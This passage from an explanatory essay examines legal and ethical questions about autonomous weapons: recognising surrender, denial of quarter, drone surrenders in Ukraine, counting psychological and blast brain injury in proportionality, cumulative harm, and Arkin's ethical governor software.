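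Sparrow does not choose between them. He thinks people who justify the laws of war by their consequences should accept the lowest standard, because a machine that meets it will kill no more surrendering soldiers than human troops would. Those who think we owe something to each surrendering soldier should ask for at least the middle one, since we owe him no less when we send a robot. The middle standard also comes closest to Article 41, whose protection depends on what an attacker should have recognised.

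### Permission, beacons and easier targets

One solution would be to require a person to approve every attack. Requiring approval only when the weapon detects a possible surrender would not protect people whose surrender it misses. But a weapon that needs approval for every attack would no longer be autonomous, and it would lose the speed and the independence from a communications link that make such weapons attractive.

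John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed limiting autonomous weapons to attacking only other unmanned systems, only troops who are firing at that moment, or only the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. He imagined robots that destroyed rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow replies that anything powerful enough to disable an artillery piece may kill its crew. "Non-lethal" weapons don't fully solve the problem either, because rubber bullets sometimes kill, and soldiers who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with non-lethal weapons.

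Another idea is a surrender beacon, a radio device that sends an internationally agreed signal. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could plausibly carry one, but it is harder to imagine every infantryman having one, and Sparrow finds it wildly implausible that insurgents would. Machines would still have to recognise other signs of surrender unless beacons became the only valid way to do it. If they did, a soldier whose beacon had broken would be unable to surrender to a machine.

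Sparrow is most hopeful about confining autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Combat between aircraft has no widely agreed way to surrender, so the problem of recognising it hardly arises. The problem is worst with infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle, where an army might also want a weapon that searches for individual people.

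### How long the weapon is on its own

A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may still be acceptable if its user can. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which can take up to forty minutes to reach a distant ship. If the ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a legitimate target when the crew fired. He says an autonomous weapon is on a "tight leash" when it chooses among a few targets already under observation and strikes them soon after launch. An underwater drone that hunts all military shipping across a wide area, including ships that nobody has observed, could be an example of a weapon on a "long leash".

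The difference between the two can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a crew fires at a soldier they can see, using a munition that cannot recognise surrender. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he surrenders or loses consciousness before it arrives, each launch kills an average of 0.001 protected soldiers. Now suppose a second weapon patrols for twelve hours and encounters 30 soldiers, one in 20 of whom is surrendering or incapacitated. If it spares 80 per cent of those and strikes the rest, each patrol kills an average of 0.3 protected soldiers (30 × 1/20 × 0.2). That is 300 times as many, even though the second weapon is far better at recognising surrender.

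These numbers are invented, and a fair comparison would also count how many lawful targets each weapon hits. But they illustrate Sparrow's point that the risk grows with the number of potential targets. He expects the risk to grow more slowly than the time the weapon spends on patrol, because captors normally take surrendered soldiers away. The risk would grow faster in an area where the weapon operates alone and nobody comes for the prisoners or the wounded.

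Sparrow accepts autonomous weapons on a tight leash but is undecided about those on a long one. He thinks a commander might ethically launch such a weapon and take responsibility for the result if the chance of striking a surrendered target were low enough. Yet he feels it would be wrong to launch one that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

He also considers the argument that a commander owes precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, so a low average risk is not enough. Taken strictly, this standard would also rule out much artillery fire.

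### When a weapon leaves no survivors

The law also forbids denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Crane (2026), in *Raising the Black Flag*, emphasises that an order to kill surrendering soldiers is itself a crime. (David Crane was the founding chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone.)

The ICRC argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may be denying quarter even if she gives no order to do so and sincerely hopes that some of the enemy will surrender. The argument applies only to weapons that strike people and cannot recognise and spare those who are clearly surrendering or defenceless. Even then, it depends on the circumstances and on how she uses the weapon. The ICRC considers the argument strongest for swarms and other large-scale uses, because a commander could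 expect repeated strikes on soldiers who were already hors de combat until nobody was left alive.

Suppose forty soldiers are holding a trench, and a commander releases sixty munitions that dive at any human-sized heat source. After the first dozen strikes, the survivors throw away their rifles and put up their hands, and the remaining munitions kill them. The commander could have predicted this at launch if she had no way to call the munitions back. If she is instead watching by video and stops the attack as soon as the hands go up, the survivors live, even though the munitions are just as bad at recognising surrender. A single munition aimed at the trench's machine-gun crew would not normally create this risk of killing soldiers who have surrendered.

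Hitoshi Nasu, a lawyer whom the ICRC cites, thinks that deploying lethal autonomous weapons without an appropriate ability to identify and spare the victims of war would violate the prohibition. He does not limit this claim to swarms.

Sparrow thinks the answer depends on whether the rule requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it intentionally. There is a good argument for the narrower reading, since an attacker generally has no duty to offer the enemy a chance to surrender first, and bombs and shells cannot recognise surrender either. But this reading is less convincing for the sixty munitions. If a commander knows that her method will leave no survivors and uses it anyway, it is hard to deny that she is fighting on that basis.

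### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

Soldiers have already surrendered to unmanned machines. According to 404 Media, surrenders to flying drones became so common after a famous incident in 2022 that Ukraine set up a programme, "I Want to Live", which used drones to help Russian soldiers surrender. A soldier could send a text message, arrange a time, wait for a drone and follow it away from the front. This removes much of the uncertainty about context, because the operator knows whom to expect and that he intends to surrender. It doesn't help a soldier who decides to surrender as a munition approaches his trench.

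The best-known surrender to ground robots took place in Kharkiv Oblast in 2025. According to Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, flying drones and explosive-carrying ground robots destroyed Russian fortifications, and the remaining soldiers surrendered as another robot approached. The brigade announced the surrender on Facebook, and *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported it on 9 July. The brigade did not give the date of the operation (Kyiv Independent, 2025).

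The soldiers wrote "We want to surrender", according to Gwara Media. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*, they wrote the message on cardboard, Ukrainian forces saw it through a drone, and drones then guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines.

Other accounts differ. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the robot broadcast "Surrender or die" and seventeen Russians came out with their hands up. *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko that apparently describes the same operation, quotes the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, as saying that his side took the position without firing a shot. That is hard to reconcile with the destroyed fortifications. Much of the story comes from the brigade, and The Star's *The killer robots are coming* (2026) notes that Ukraine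 is eager to show its advances to Western partners. The surrender is plausible, but the details are uncertain.

According to Kottasová and colleagues, a pilot controlled the robots from miles away from the front line, although the Star refers to an "automated attack". The machines carried the camera and the explosives, but people judged that the soldiers had surrendered. The episode therefore shows that soldiers can surrender to a machine with no enemy soldier in sight, and that a distant crew can accept, but it isn't evidence that software can recognise surrender. Soldiers also improvise their signals. Software can read handwriting, but a designer would first have to anticipate that writing on a piece of cardboard could be a reason to hold fire.

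RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from one such capture, and predicts that ground robots will matter mainly in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

### Whether a machine can afford to wait

Heller points out that a machine has no life to protect, so it can wait longer than a soldier. An army could therefore deal with feigned surrender by programming its weapons to treat every apparent surrender as genuine and accepting that it would lose some machines to tricks.

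Canning's idea of attacking only troops who are firing would make this patience a fixed rule. Sparrow agrees that such troops have clearly not surrendered. But he objects that the enemy would quickly learn to stop firing whenever the weapon was near, which would be lawful, and that the weapon could not attack troops who were manoeuvring or holding an important position. He admits that a weapon that silences enemy guns just by circling overhead would have significant military value, and someone mainly concerned with protecting surrendering soldiers might consider it a very good weapon.

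As at the checkpoint, a commander with soldiers to protect may shorten the wait. Even a long wait helps only if it provides new information. A surrendering man can use the time to drop his rifle, step into the open and kneel, but an unconscious man cannot. Ten minutes without movement is some evidence that a man is incapacitated, though a sniper can lie still for just as long.

An army can also get most of this benefit from remote control, which leaves the judgement to a person. In Kharkiv, the pilot was miles from the Russians' rifles and could safely wait while someone read a cardboard sign. An autonomous weapon has an advantage over a remotely controlled one when the communications link fails, but then nobody can call off the strike if the software misses a surrender.

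## Psychological harm and hidden brain injury: what counts as civilian harm

A weapon that struck only enemy fighters and spared everyone who tried to surrender could still harm people nearby. The proportionality rule requires its user to weigh the expected harm, including "injury to civilians", against the military advantage. Suppose a munition destroys an ammunition lorry outside a block of flats, and nobody in the flats is visibly injured. A year later, a girl who watched from an upstairs window still has nightmares and will not go outside, and a man who was on the ground floor has constant headaches and forgets words.

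Lawyers disagree about whether the rule counts the girl as injured. The man may have brain damage that an ordinary hospital scan may not show. A designer who wants a weapon to count civilian injuries has to decide how to treat both cases without an established answer.

### Whether "injury" includes the mind

Lawyers have traditionally read "injury" as bodily harm, such as burns, blindness or the loss of a limb. The treaty does not define the word, and most military manuals repeat it without defining it. Eliav Lieblich, an international lawyer, argued in 2014 that psychological harm can count even without a physical wound, because the ordinary meaning of "injury" is wide enough to include it and the treaty's purpose is to protect civilians.

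Additional Protocol I bans mental torture and violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians, but its proportionality rule does not mention mental harm. One objection to counting mental harm under that rule is that the states that drafted the Protocol could have included it and did not. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, replies that the omission was probably an oversight. Two people who took part in the negotiations told her that, as they remembered it, mental harm had not come up. She suggests that nobody then thought of attacks, as opposed to torture, as a cause of it.

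That explanation is a little hard to reconcile with the ban on spreading terror, which is in the same article as the proportionality rule. The drafters clearly knew that bombing frightens people. According to the negotiating record, they meant the ban to exclude terror that is a side effect of a lawful attack, but this is evidence only about the scope of the ban. Terror during an air raid is also different from a disorder that lasts for years, and the drafters may well have considered only the fear. American psychiatrists added post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to their diagnostic manual only in 1980, three years after states adopted the Protocol.

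Sarah Knuckey and colleagues argue that an attacker should count serious, long-term harm to mental health, because newer medical research has made such harm a foreseeable result of traumatic events.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of targeting, and Chad Highfill, a US Army lawyer, take a narrower view. In *Invisible Injuries* (2018), they accept psychological conditions as "injury" when physical damage to the brain causes them, but regard including purely psychological harm as an aspiration rather than existing law. Yet the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations that Schmitt edited, treats severe mental suffering as tantamount to injury when it defines a cyber attack.

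In the most recent of these contributions, *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law*, Diamond and van Benthem (2026) lean towards Lieblich's view. They find no convincing reason to restrict "injury" to the body, and point out that another article of the Protocol refers to injury to health as well as to the body. They would exclude general feelings of fear but count harm above some level of severity, such as PTSD in someone who witnessed an attack.

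These readings would treat the two people in the flats as follows.

| Reading of "injury" | The girl with nightmares | The man with headaches and memory loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm only | Does not count | Counts if the blast damaged his brain |
| Schmitt and Highfill | Does not count | Counts if the blast damaged his brain, along with any depression the damage causes |
| Lieblich, Knuckey and colleagues, Diamond and van Benthem | Counts if her condition is serious, for example PTSD | Counts |
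| Gillard | No reason in principle to leave her out. The severity of her condition affects how much it weighs | Counts, weighted in the same way |

If severity is a threshold for counting psychological harm, a planner leaves out anyone whose symptoms fall just short of a diagnosis. If it is a weight, the planner counts that person, but somewhat less than someone with full PTSD. Gillard's approach treats severity as a weight, which matches how planners treat physical wounds, since nobody excludes a broken finger from "injury" just because a lost hand is more serious.

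### Causation, measurement and paralysis

Anyone who accepts Lieblich's reading must still explain how a commander could apply it, and the hardest problem is causation. The rule concerns the harm expected from a particular attack, but a woman in a besieged town may live through many explosions, go hungry, and lose her home and her brother. If she develops PTSD, it may be impossible to say which strike caused it.

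Proportionality rests on forecasts, and planners already forecast wounds without knowing which passer-by a shell's fragments will hit. Diamond and van Benthem suggest that armies could forecast mental harm in a similar way, by studying how common disorders are in a population and how attacks change their frequency. Attackers must also count indirect harm if it was reasonably foreseeable. Gillard gives the example of an attack on a power station that stops water purification and so causes an outbreak of disease.

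This reply works better in principle than in practice. A commander needs to know how many more cases one more strike will cause. She cannot work that out from a single survey, even if it shows that a quarter of a town's people have a disorder after a year of war.

Measuring mental harm is a lesser problem. Two children can watch the same explosion, and one recovers within a month while the other never does. Planners can still give less weight to harm that is unlikely or mild, and Gillard doubts that this is any harder for mental harm than for other kinds. Commanders already have to weigh civilian deaths against the destruction of a bridge, even though those have no common unit either.

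It is harder to decide which symptoms should count as mental harm. Diagnostic manuals base their lists of symptoms mostly on Western patients, and Diamond and van Benthem acknowledge that relying on them could impose a foreign idea of mental harm on the people affected. Anushka Patel and Brian Hall, for example, report that among Cambodian refugees "thinking a lot" was a more prominent reaction to trauma than any of the symptoms listed for PTSD. A commander who counted only expected cases of PTSD would miss some people who react in this way.

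Most supporters of including mental harm want a threshold of severity, mainly because nearly every attack near civilians frightens someone. If all fear counted as injury, an army might be unable to fight lawfully in any town. This worry seems overstated even without a threshold, because the rule forbids only excessive harm, and a few sleepless nights, like a few bruises, would rarely outweigh the destruction of a rocket launcher.

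Time is a more practical constraint. Gillard thinks planners could consider mental harm more easily when preparing an attack in advance than when making decisions during a battle. An autonomous weapon falls between these cases because its user may have days to prepare before activating it but doesn't know which strikes she is preparing for.

### Brain injuries from blast

The case of the man on the ground floor raises a different problem. Few lawyers would deny that brain damage is an injury, but an attacker has to be able to foresee it.

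During the First World War, doctors argued over whether soldiers with "shell shock" had concussions or had broken down under the strain, since many had no visible wounds. Schmitt and Highfill describe what researchers knew by 2018. An explosion can injure the brain through the pressure wave itself, through flying debris, or by jolting the head. As the brain moves inside the skull, the long fibres that connect its cells stretch and tear. Swelling or bleeding may do further damage over the following minutes and days. The results include headaches, confusion, memory loss and poor balance, which may pass quickly or become permanent.

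Between 2000 and 2017, the US Department of Defense recorded about 375,000 traumatic brain injuries among its personnel and classed 82 per cent as mild. A mild injury does not show up on standard scans, so doctors usually depend on what patients tell them. In one study of service members with concussion from a blast, 74 per cent had abnormalities on advanced brain scans five years later, although standard scans nearer the time of the blast had found nothing.

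A 2009 review by the US Institute of Medicine also linked brain injury to later seizures, dementia, depression and aggression, among other conditions. US rules on veterans' claims now attribute depression to a mild brain injury if it appears within a year of the injury, and some dementias to a moderate or severe brain injury if they appear within fifteen years.

In 2014 an international meeting of specialists concluded that nobody could yet give a scientifically valid safe distance from an explosion. The US Army had fitted thousands of soldiers' helmets with blast sensors, but decided in 2016 not to issue them on a large scale because the readings did not correspond consistently to brain injuries. Almost all the research was on soldiers, whereas civilians have no helmets and include small children and old people. In a town, walls also reflect the blast and may make it worse.

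From this, Schmitt and Highfill conclude that it was arguably premature in 2018 to require commanders to include brain injury in proportionality assessments. Commanders would have to include it once scientists could predict with reasonable certainty how likely a civilian at a given distance was to be injured this way, and once that knowledge was reasonably available to the people planning the attack. Later illnesses would count, even if they appeared years after the attack, once researchers had also established that the injury causes them.

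This standard is stricter than Gillard's, which requires harm to be reasonably foreseeable but not to reach any particular degree of certainty. If planners can foresee that a blast may cause brain injuries but can only put the chance between 5 and 30 per cent, under her approach they would count the harm and give it limited weight. Schmitt and Highfill would probably leave it out until the estimate improved, which treats a poorly known risk as zero.

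The United States requires all its troops within 50 metres of an explosion to undergo screening for brain injury. Schmitt and Highfill point out that this policy responds to a possibility and does not show that an injury is probable. But an army that examines its own soldiers at 40 metres can hardly claim that nobody there had thought a child at the same distance might be hurt.

They do think commanders already have some duty here. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and they think this covers blast effects as far as is reasonable given current science. If two weapons would destroy the lorry equally well, the attacker might have to use the one with the smaller blast, or change the fuse or the angle of the strike. They argue that an attacker who expected the explosion to injure civilians' brains would have to use a cyber operation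 instead if it could disable the target with no loss of military advantage.

Their distinction between brain injury and purely psychological harm is also difficult to apply. The symptoms of depression and PTSD often overlap with those of a concussion, and a concussion can make PTSD more likely or more severe. If the girl at the window and the man below both had nightmares, an attacker would have to count his and ignore hers, even though a doctor might not be able to tell whether the blast had injured either brain.

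### Living under drones and bombardment

War harms mental health. The World Health Organization estimates that 22 per cent of people who have lived through war or conflict in the previous ten years have depression, anxiety, PTSD, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. The estimate includes people who would have had a disorder in peacetime. It also combines the effects of bombing with those of hunger, displacement, sexual violence and the loss of relatives.

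Many studies of particular wars have the same limitation. Diamond and van Benthem cite surveys of young adults in Gaza and of people affected by the war in Ukraine. Both are cross-sectional, recording each person's symptoms and experiences at one point in time. Such surveys can show that people who report more bombing also report more symptoms, but they cannot easily separate the effects of the bombing from those of everything else that happened to the same people. People who are already anxious may also remember more explosions.

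Armed drones add a psychological harm that ordinary bombing does not, because they can stay overhead for hours without firing. The best-known study of people living under them is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University. It draws on more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts about American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan. Residents described drones circling day and night and a constant fear of being struck. Some avoided funerals and other gatherings, or kept their children home from school.

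These accounts are good evidence that people feared the drones and changed their lives because of them, but much weaker evidence of how many people became ill. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the researchers did not compare them with people in a similar district without drones. The Pakistani army and armed groups were also fighting in the region, so some of the distress would have existed without the drones.

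To isolate the effect of drones, researchers would need to compare places with similar fighting but different numbers of drones. Suppose 10 per cent of people have an anxiety disorder in a peaceful district, 25 per cent in a district with ground fighting, and 30 per cent in a district with the same ground fighting and drones overhead. The drones probably account for 5 percentage points, the difference between the second and third districts. Comparing the third district only with the peaceful one would attribute all 20 points to drones, including the 15 that probably come from ground fighting. Even the 5-point estimate would be uncertain, because armies send drones where they think the enemy is, and those places may differ in other ways.

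The drones over Pakistan had human pilots, so the study does not show whether an autonomous weapon would frighten people more. Someone on the ground probably could not tell the difference by looking up, but she might be more afraid if she knew that a machine was matching her to a target profile and did not know what was in it.

The proportionality rule also has a gap, since it applies only to attacks, which the law defines as acts of violence. A drone that circles over a village for a month without firing is not attacking it. The duty of constant care is broader because it covers military operations in general. Diamond and van Benthem argue that this duty includes mental harm, which would require an army to consider how the circling affects the people below.

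### One strike, then fifty strikes

The importance of all this for a machine is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a commander sends autonomous munitions against mortar crews who fire from a crowded part of a town with 2,000 residents. Her planners expect each strike to kill one civilian and wound two. About 200 residents will be close enough to see the explosion or feel the ground shake. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

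If she counts only deaths and wounds, she weighs three casualties against the destruction of a mortar crew. If 2 per cent of people who go through a strike for the first time develop a lasting psychological disorder, she should expect another four people to suffer, more than the strike kills and wounds. This may not change her decision if the mortar is killing people every day, but it could if the crew has run out of shells.

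The fiftieth strike is different because the residents have already been through others. Suppose the strikes come in five rounds of ten, and each round exposes every resident once. Suppose also that the risk of developing a disorder, for anyone still healthy, rises by two percentage points each round, from 2 per cent in the first to 10 per cent in the fifth. By the start of the last round, about 370 people already have a disorder, and each strike in that round adds about 16 more.

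| What the planners calculate | Dead | Wounded | New cases of lasting psychological injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike, counting only deaths and wounds | 1 | 2 | Not counted |
| The first strike | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The fiftieth strike, if they ignore the earlier ones | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| The fiftieth strike, if they include the effect of the earlier ones | 1 | 2 | About 16 |
| All fifty strikes | 50 | 100 | About 536 |

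Software that assessed each strike as if it were the first would predict four cases every time, or 200 in total. The actual total would be about 536, more than one resident in four. This result depends on repeated exposure making people more vulnerable. If they got used to the explosions instead, the software would overestimate the harm. Diamond and van Benthem expect people to be more susceptible after a long or intense conflict, or after displacement and hunger.

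The law is fairly clear about part of this error. According to Diamond and van Benthem, an attacker must take account of a population's vulnerability even if her own earlier, lawful attacks caused it. Gillard reasons similarly about buildings, arguing that damage to a water treatment plant matters more if previous attacks have damaged the town's other plants. So the commander should use 16 for the fiftieth strike, provided she could reasonably have foreseen that figure.

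It is much less clear whether she must also weigh the 536. In 2000, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a series of attacks, each in a grey area between lawful and unlawful, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. Later that year, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia rejected this idea, at least as a basis for criminal charges. It reasoned that a series of lawful attacks is not a crime merely because there are many of them.

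Gillard sides with the critics. Like the ICRC, she would assess strikes together only when they belong to one larger attack, which for her means that the military advantage of one depends on the others. The attacker must then add up both the harm and the advantage. If the fifty mortar crews are unrelated, the commander never has to weigh the total of 536 cases of psychological injury against any military advantage. Gillard thinks repeated heavy harm of this kind should instead raise doubts about whether the attacker is taking the precautions Article 57 requires.

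Noam Lubell and Amichai Cohen have proposed a "strategic" test, in which a state would, throughout the conflict, weigh the total harm against its war aims. This would take the 536 into account, but a government that believes it is fighting for its survival will rarely find any total excessive.

Diamond and van Benthem rely mainly on the constant care provision, which does not depend on dividing a campaign into separate attacks. Some lawyers read it as a general principle that the more specific precautions put into practice, and think it imposes no duties of its own. Diamond and van Benthem reply that the text says care "shall be taken", and that the sentence would have no effect if it imposed no duties of its own. On their view, the commander must consider what previous strikes did to the town before ordering the next one, and reduce the harm where she reasonably can. She could wait for the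 crews to move to open ground or, if the noise of circling munitions is part of the problem, launch them only when a mortar fires.

This duty is broad but weak, because it requires reasonable effort rather than a particular result. Diamond and van Benthem concede that armies have wide discretion and could use it to sidestep the duty. But they hold that an army must at least have a procedure for assessing cumulative mental harm, because without one it cannot be taking constant care to avoid that harm.

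Autonomy can make the problem worse if munitions don't share a record of earlier strikes. Fifty munitions with the same stored estimate would each treat the town as untouched, whereas a human planner would at least remember bombing the same street last week. But engineers could fairly easily give the munitions a shared record, which would be more complete than a tired officer's memory.

### What planners count and what a machine would need

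Human planners do not set a high standard for counting these harms. Gillard found that most of the state practice she examined ignored mental harm, though she could not tell whether states thought the law did not require them to consider it or found doing so too difficult. According to Schmitt and Highfill, the method American forces used in 2018 to estimate civilian casualties covered blast, fragments, debris thrown from the crater and collapsing buildings, but not effects on the brain. A 2023 US Department of Defense instruction defined civilian harm as casualties and damage to civilian objects. Forces were to consider other adverse effects only as far as practicable.

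NATO has gone somewhat further. In its 2021 targeting doctrine, it recognises that attacks can have unwanted psychological effects and advises planners to study the society they are operating in. It also warns that these effects may be harder to predict than physical ones.

A machine that copied current practice would therefore leave out the girl at the window, and probably the man downstairs. Software that estimates civilian harm before a strike, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed for autonomous weapons, could include them only if people first supplied several things:

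- a decision about which conditions count, and whether there is a minimum severity
- estimates of how likely each condition is, depending on the munition, the distance and what people have already been through
- a record of earlier strikes, displacement and hunger in the area, including harm done by the enemy
- a way of weighing these conditions against deaths, wounds and military advantage

Brain injury would be the easiest harm to add. Schmitt and Highfill suggest that researchers could calculate, for each type of munition, the radius within which brain injury is unacceptably likely, as planners already do for other blast effects. A weapon's software could then check whether anyone was within that radius, although its sensors would often miss people behind walls.

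Lasting psychological injury is harder to assess, because the relevant facts are mostly invisible from the air. A camera can show that a street has 40 people in it, but not that half of them fled another town in the spring or that the only clinic has closed. An army would have to collect this information in advance, and Diamond and van Benthem think the army would need psychologists and psychiatrists to help interpret it.

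The estimates would also need correcting after each strike. A drone can photograph a collapsed wall within minutes, and the software can compare the damage with what it predicted. But nightmares and memory loss may not be discovered for months, and only if someone asks about them. Many of the people affected live in enemy-controlled areas with few doctors and no obligation to report brain injuries, so an attacker might launch all fifty strikes before having any data on the harm from the first.

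## Arkin's ethical governor: proportionality and guilt written as software

In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built prototype software that estimates the civilian harm an attack would cause, checks whether the attack would comply with the law of war, and blocks it if not. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Arkin called the software an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit his team with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

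A programmer can't leave the word "excessive" undefined, as lawyers can. Arkin's design is interesting in large part because of what he used in its place.

### Robots without fear or anger

In his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin hypothesizes that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers currently do. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives several reasons. Like Heller, he argues that a robot need not protect itself and so can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It could carry sensors that see through walls, combine reports from many sources faster than a person can, and record violations by the soldiers working alongside it.

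Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. This may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

His main evidence about soldiers is a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Arkin cites these answers, among others:

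| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About one in ten also said they had mistreated noncombatants, and soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

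These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure how often soldiers attack the wrong people. Wood (2007) explains in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that "mistreating" meant stealing from noncombatants, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. Whether software or a remote human pilot controlled it, an armed drone could not steal from people or kick them, but it could still damage property unnecessarily. The survey team had never assessed ethics before and wrote its questions from scratch, according to *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated someone.

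Pollock credited good leadership and training with restraining the troops, and the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, included strategies to improve ethics training. Arkin doubts that training can do enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, and lists many reasons they break it, including revenge, inexperience, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not seek revenge, but unclear orders and pressure for a body count could still affect its actions through the people who write its instructions.

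Arkin also cites interviews indicating that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the opportunity. Historians have since questioned that figure. If it is even roughly right, soldiers' feelings prevented much killing as well as causing some.

### From a proposed attack to permission

The governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software, which proposes an attack, and its weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

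1. It turns sensor readings, map data and mission orders into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility". It renews these every time the control software proposes an action.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement (a military's own orders about when its forces may fire). If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks a list of obligations. Unless the rules of engagement require an attack on this target, it blocks the attack.
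4. It searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does as little civilian harm as possible.
5. It permits the attack if the expected harm is acceptable given the target's military importance, and otherwise blocks it.

In simplified notation, the weapon may fire only if:

```
a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility
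AND  C ≥ T
AND  no prohibition applies
AND  at least one obligation applies
AND  H(w, a) ≤ L(N)  for some weapon w and aim point a
```

C is the software's certainty that it has identified the target correctly, and T is the minimum certainty required. H is the expected civilian harm, N is the military necessity of destroying the target, and L(N) is the most harm the operators will accept at that level of necessity.

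The governor can only prevent attacks, and it blocks them by default. If C is too low, the robot can move or look again to get better evidence. When a prohibition blocks an attack, the software reports which one to the operator. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies him as protected and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner. But this step works only if the robot can already recognise surrender, which is the difficulty Sparrow raised.

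In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside an area where it has permission to attack. The control software proposes an attack. The governor classifies the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack, because attacking targets near such landmarks is prohibited.

The result is humane, but the governor holds fire only because somebody entered the cemetery on a map, whereas a soldier might do so because it was a funeral. If the same mourners stood in an open field, this prohibition would not apply, and the software would have to recognise any civilians among them and include them in its estimate of harm.

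In another of the team's simulations, the drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor calculates a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because, on the scale the team had chosen, the convoy is important enough to justify limited civilian harm.

### An example with three weapons

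Suppose a drone finds an enemy rocket launcher beside a row of workshops. It carries three weapons, and for each the software has already found the aim point that endangers the fewest civilians. As in the team's prototype, the software evaluates the most effective weapon first and moves to a weaker one if the expected harm is too high. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian casualties | Limit at which the software chooses it |
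|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | 95% | 6 | 6 or more |
| Missile | 80% | 1.5 | From 1.5 to just under 6 |
| Gun | 35% | 0.2 | From 0.2 to just under 1.5 |
| None | 0% | 0 | Below 0.2 |

The second and third columns are predictions. Weapons tests can improve the second, and a better count of the people in the workshops can improve the third. A person has to set the limit by deciding how many civilian casualties the destruction of this launcher would justify, because no measurement of the launcher or the street can show whether the limit should be 1, 2 or 8. After that, the software only does arithmetic, and changing the limit alone can change its output from holding fire to dropping the bomb.

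The prototype used a table for this decision, with military necessity on a scale from 1 to 5. It permitted no collateral damage at level 1 and a high amount at level 5. The team described the values as hypothetical. Even estimating harm requires judgement if the estimate combines casualties with damage to buildings, because someone has to decide how much a ruined workshop counts compared with an injured mechanic. Setting the minimum certainty T also means choosing how much risk civilians should bear.

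The calculation is still useful. Suppose the drone can fire one missile, check the result, and fire another only if the first misses. If the launcher stays put and each missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it and an expected 1.5 casualties, the overall chance of destroying it rises to 96 per cent (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), with 1.8 expected casualties (1.5 + 0.2 × 1.5). This option is more likely than the bomb to destroy the launcher and has fewer expected casualties, but an officer in a hurry might not have thought of it. Arkin and colleagues claim that their method considers more options than a typical soldier would, which is plausible.

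### How armed forces estimate collateral damage

Armed forces already make predictions of this kind. Under a 2012 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American planners first confirm the target and look for civilian or specially protected buildings nearby. They then draw a hazard area around the aim point, whose size depends on the weapon. If civilian buildings fall inside it, they check whether a smaller weapon, a different fuse or another direction of attack would spare them. If some buildings remain at risk, planners estimate casualties from the size of the affected area and the number of people usually in such buildings at that time of day.

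The method does not predict who will happen to walk or drive past. It has also left out some kinds of injury, as the last section described.

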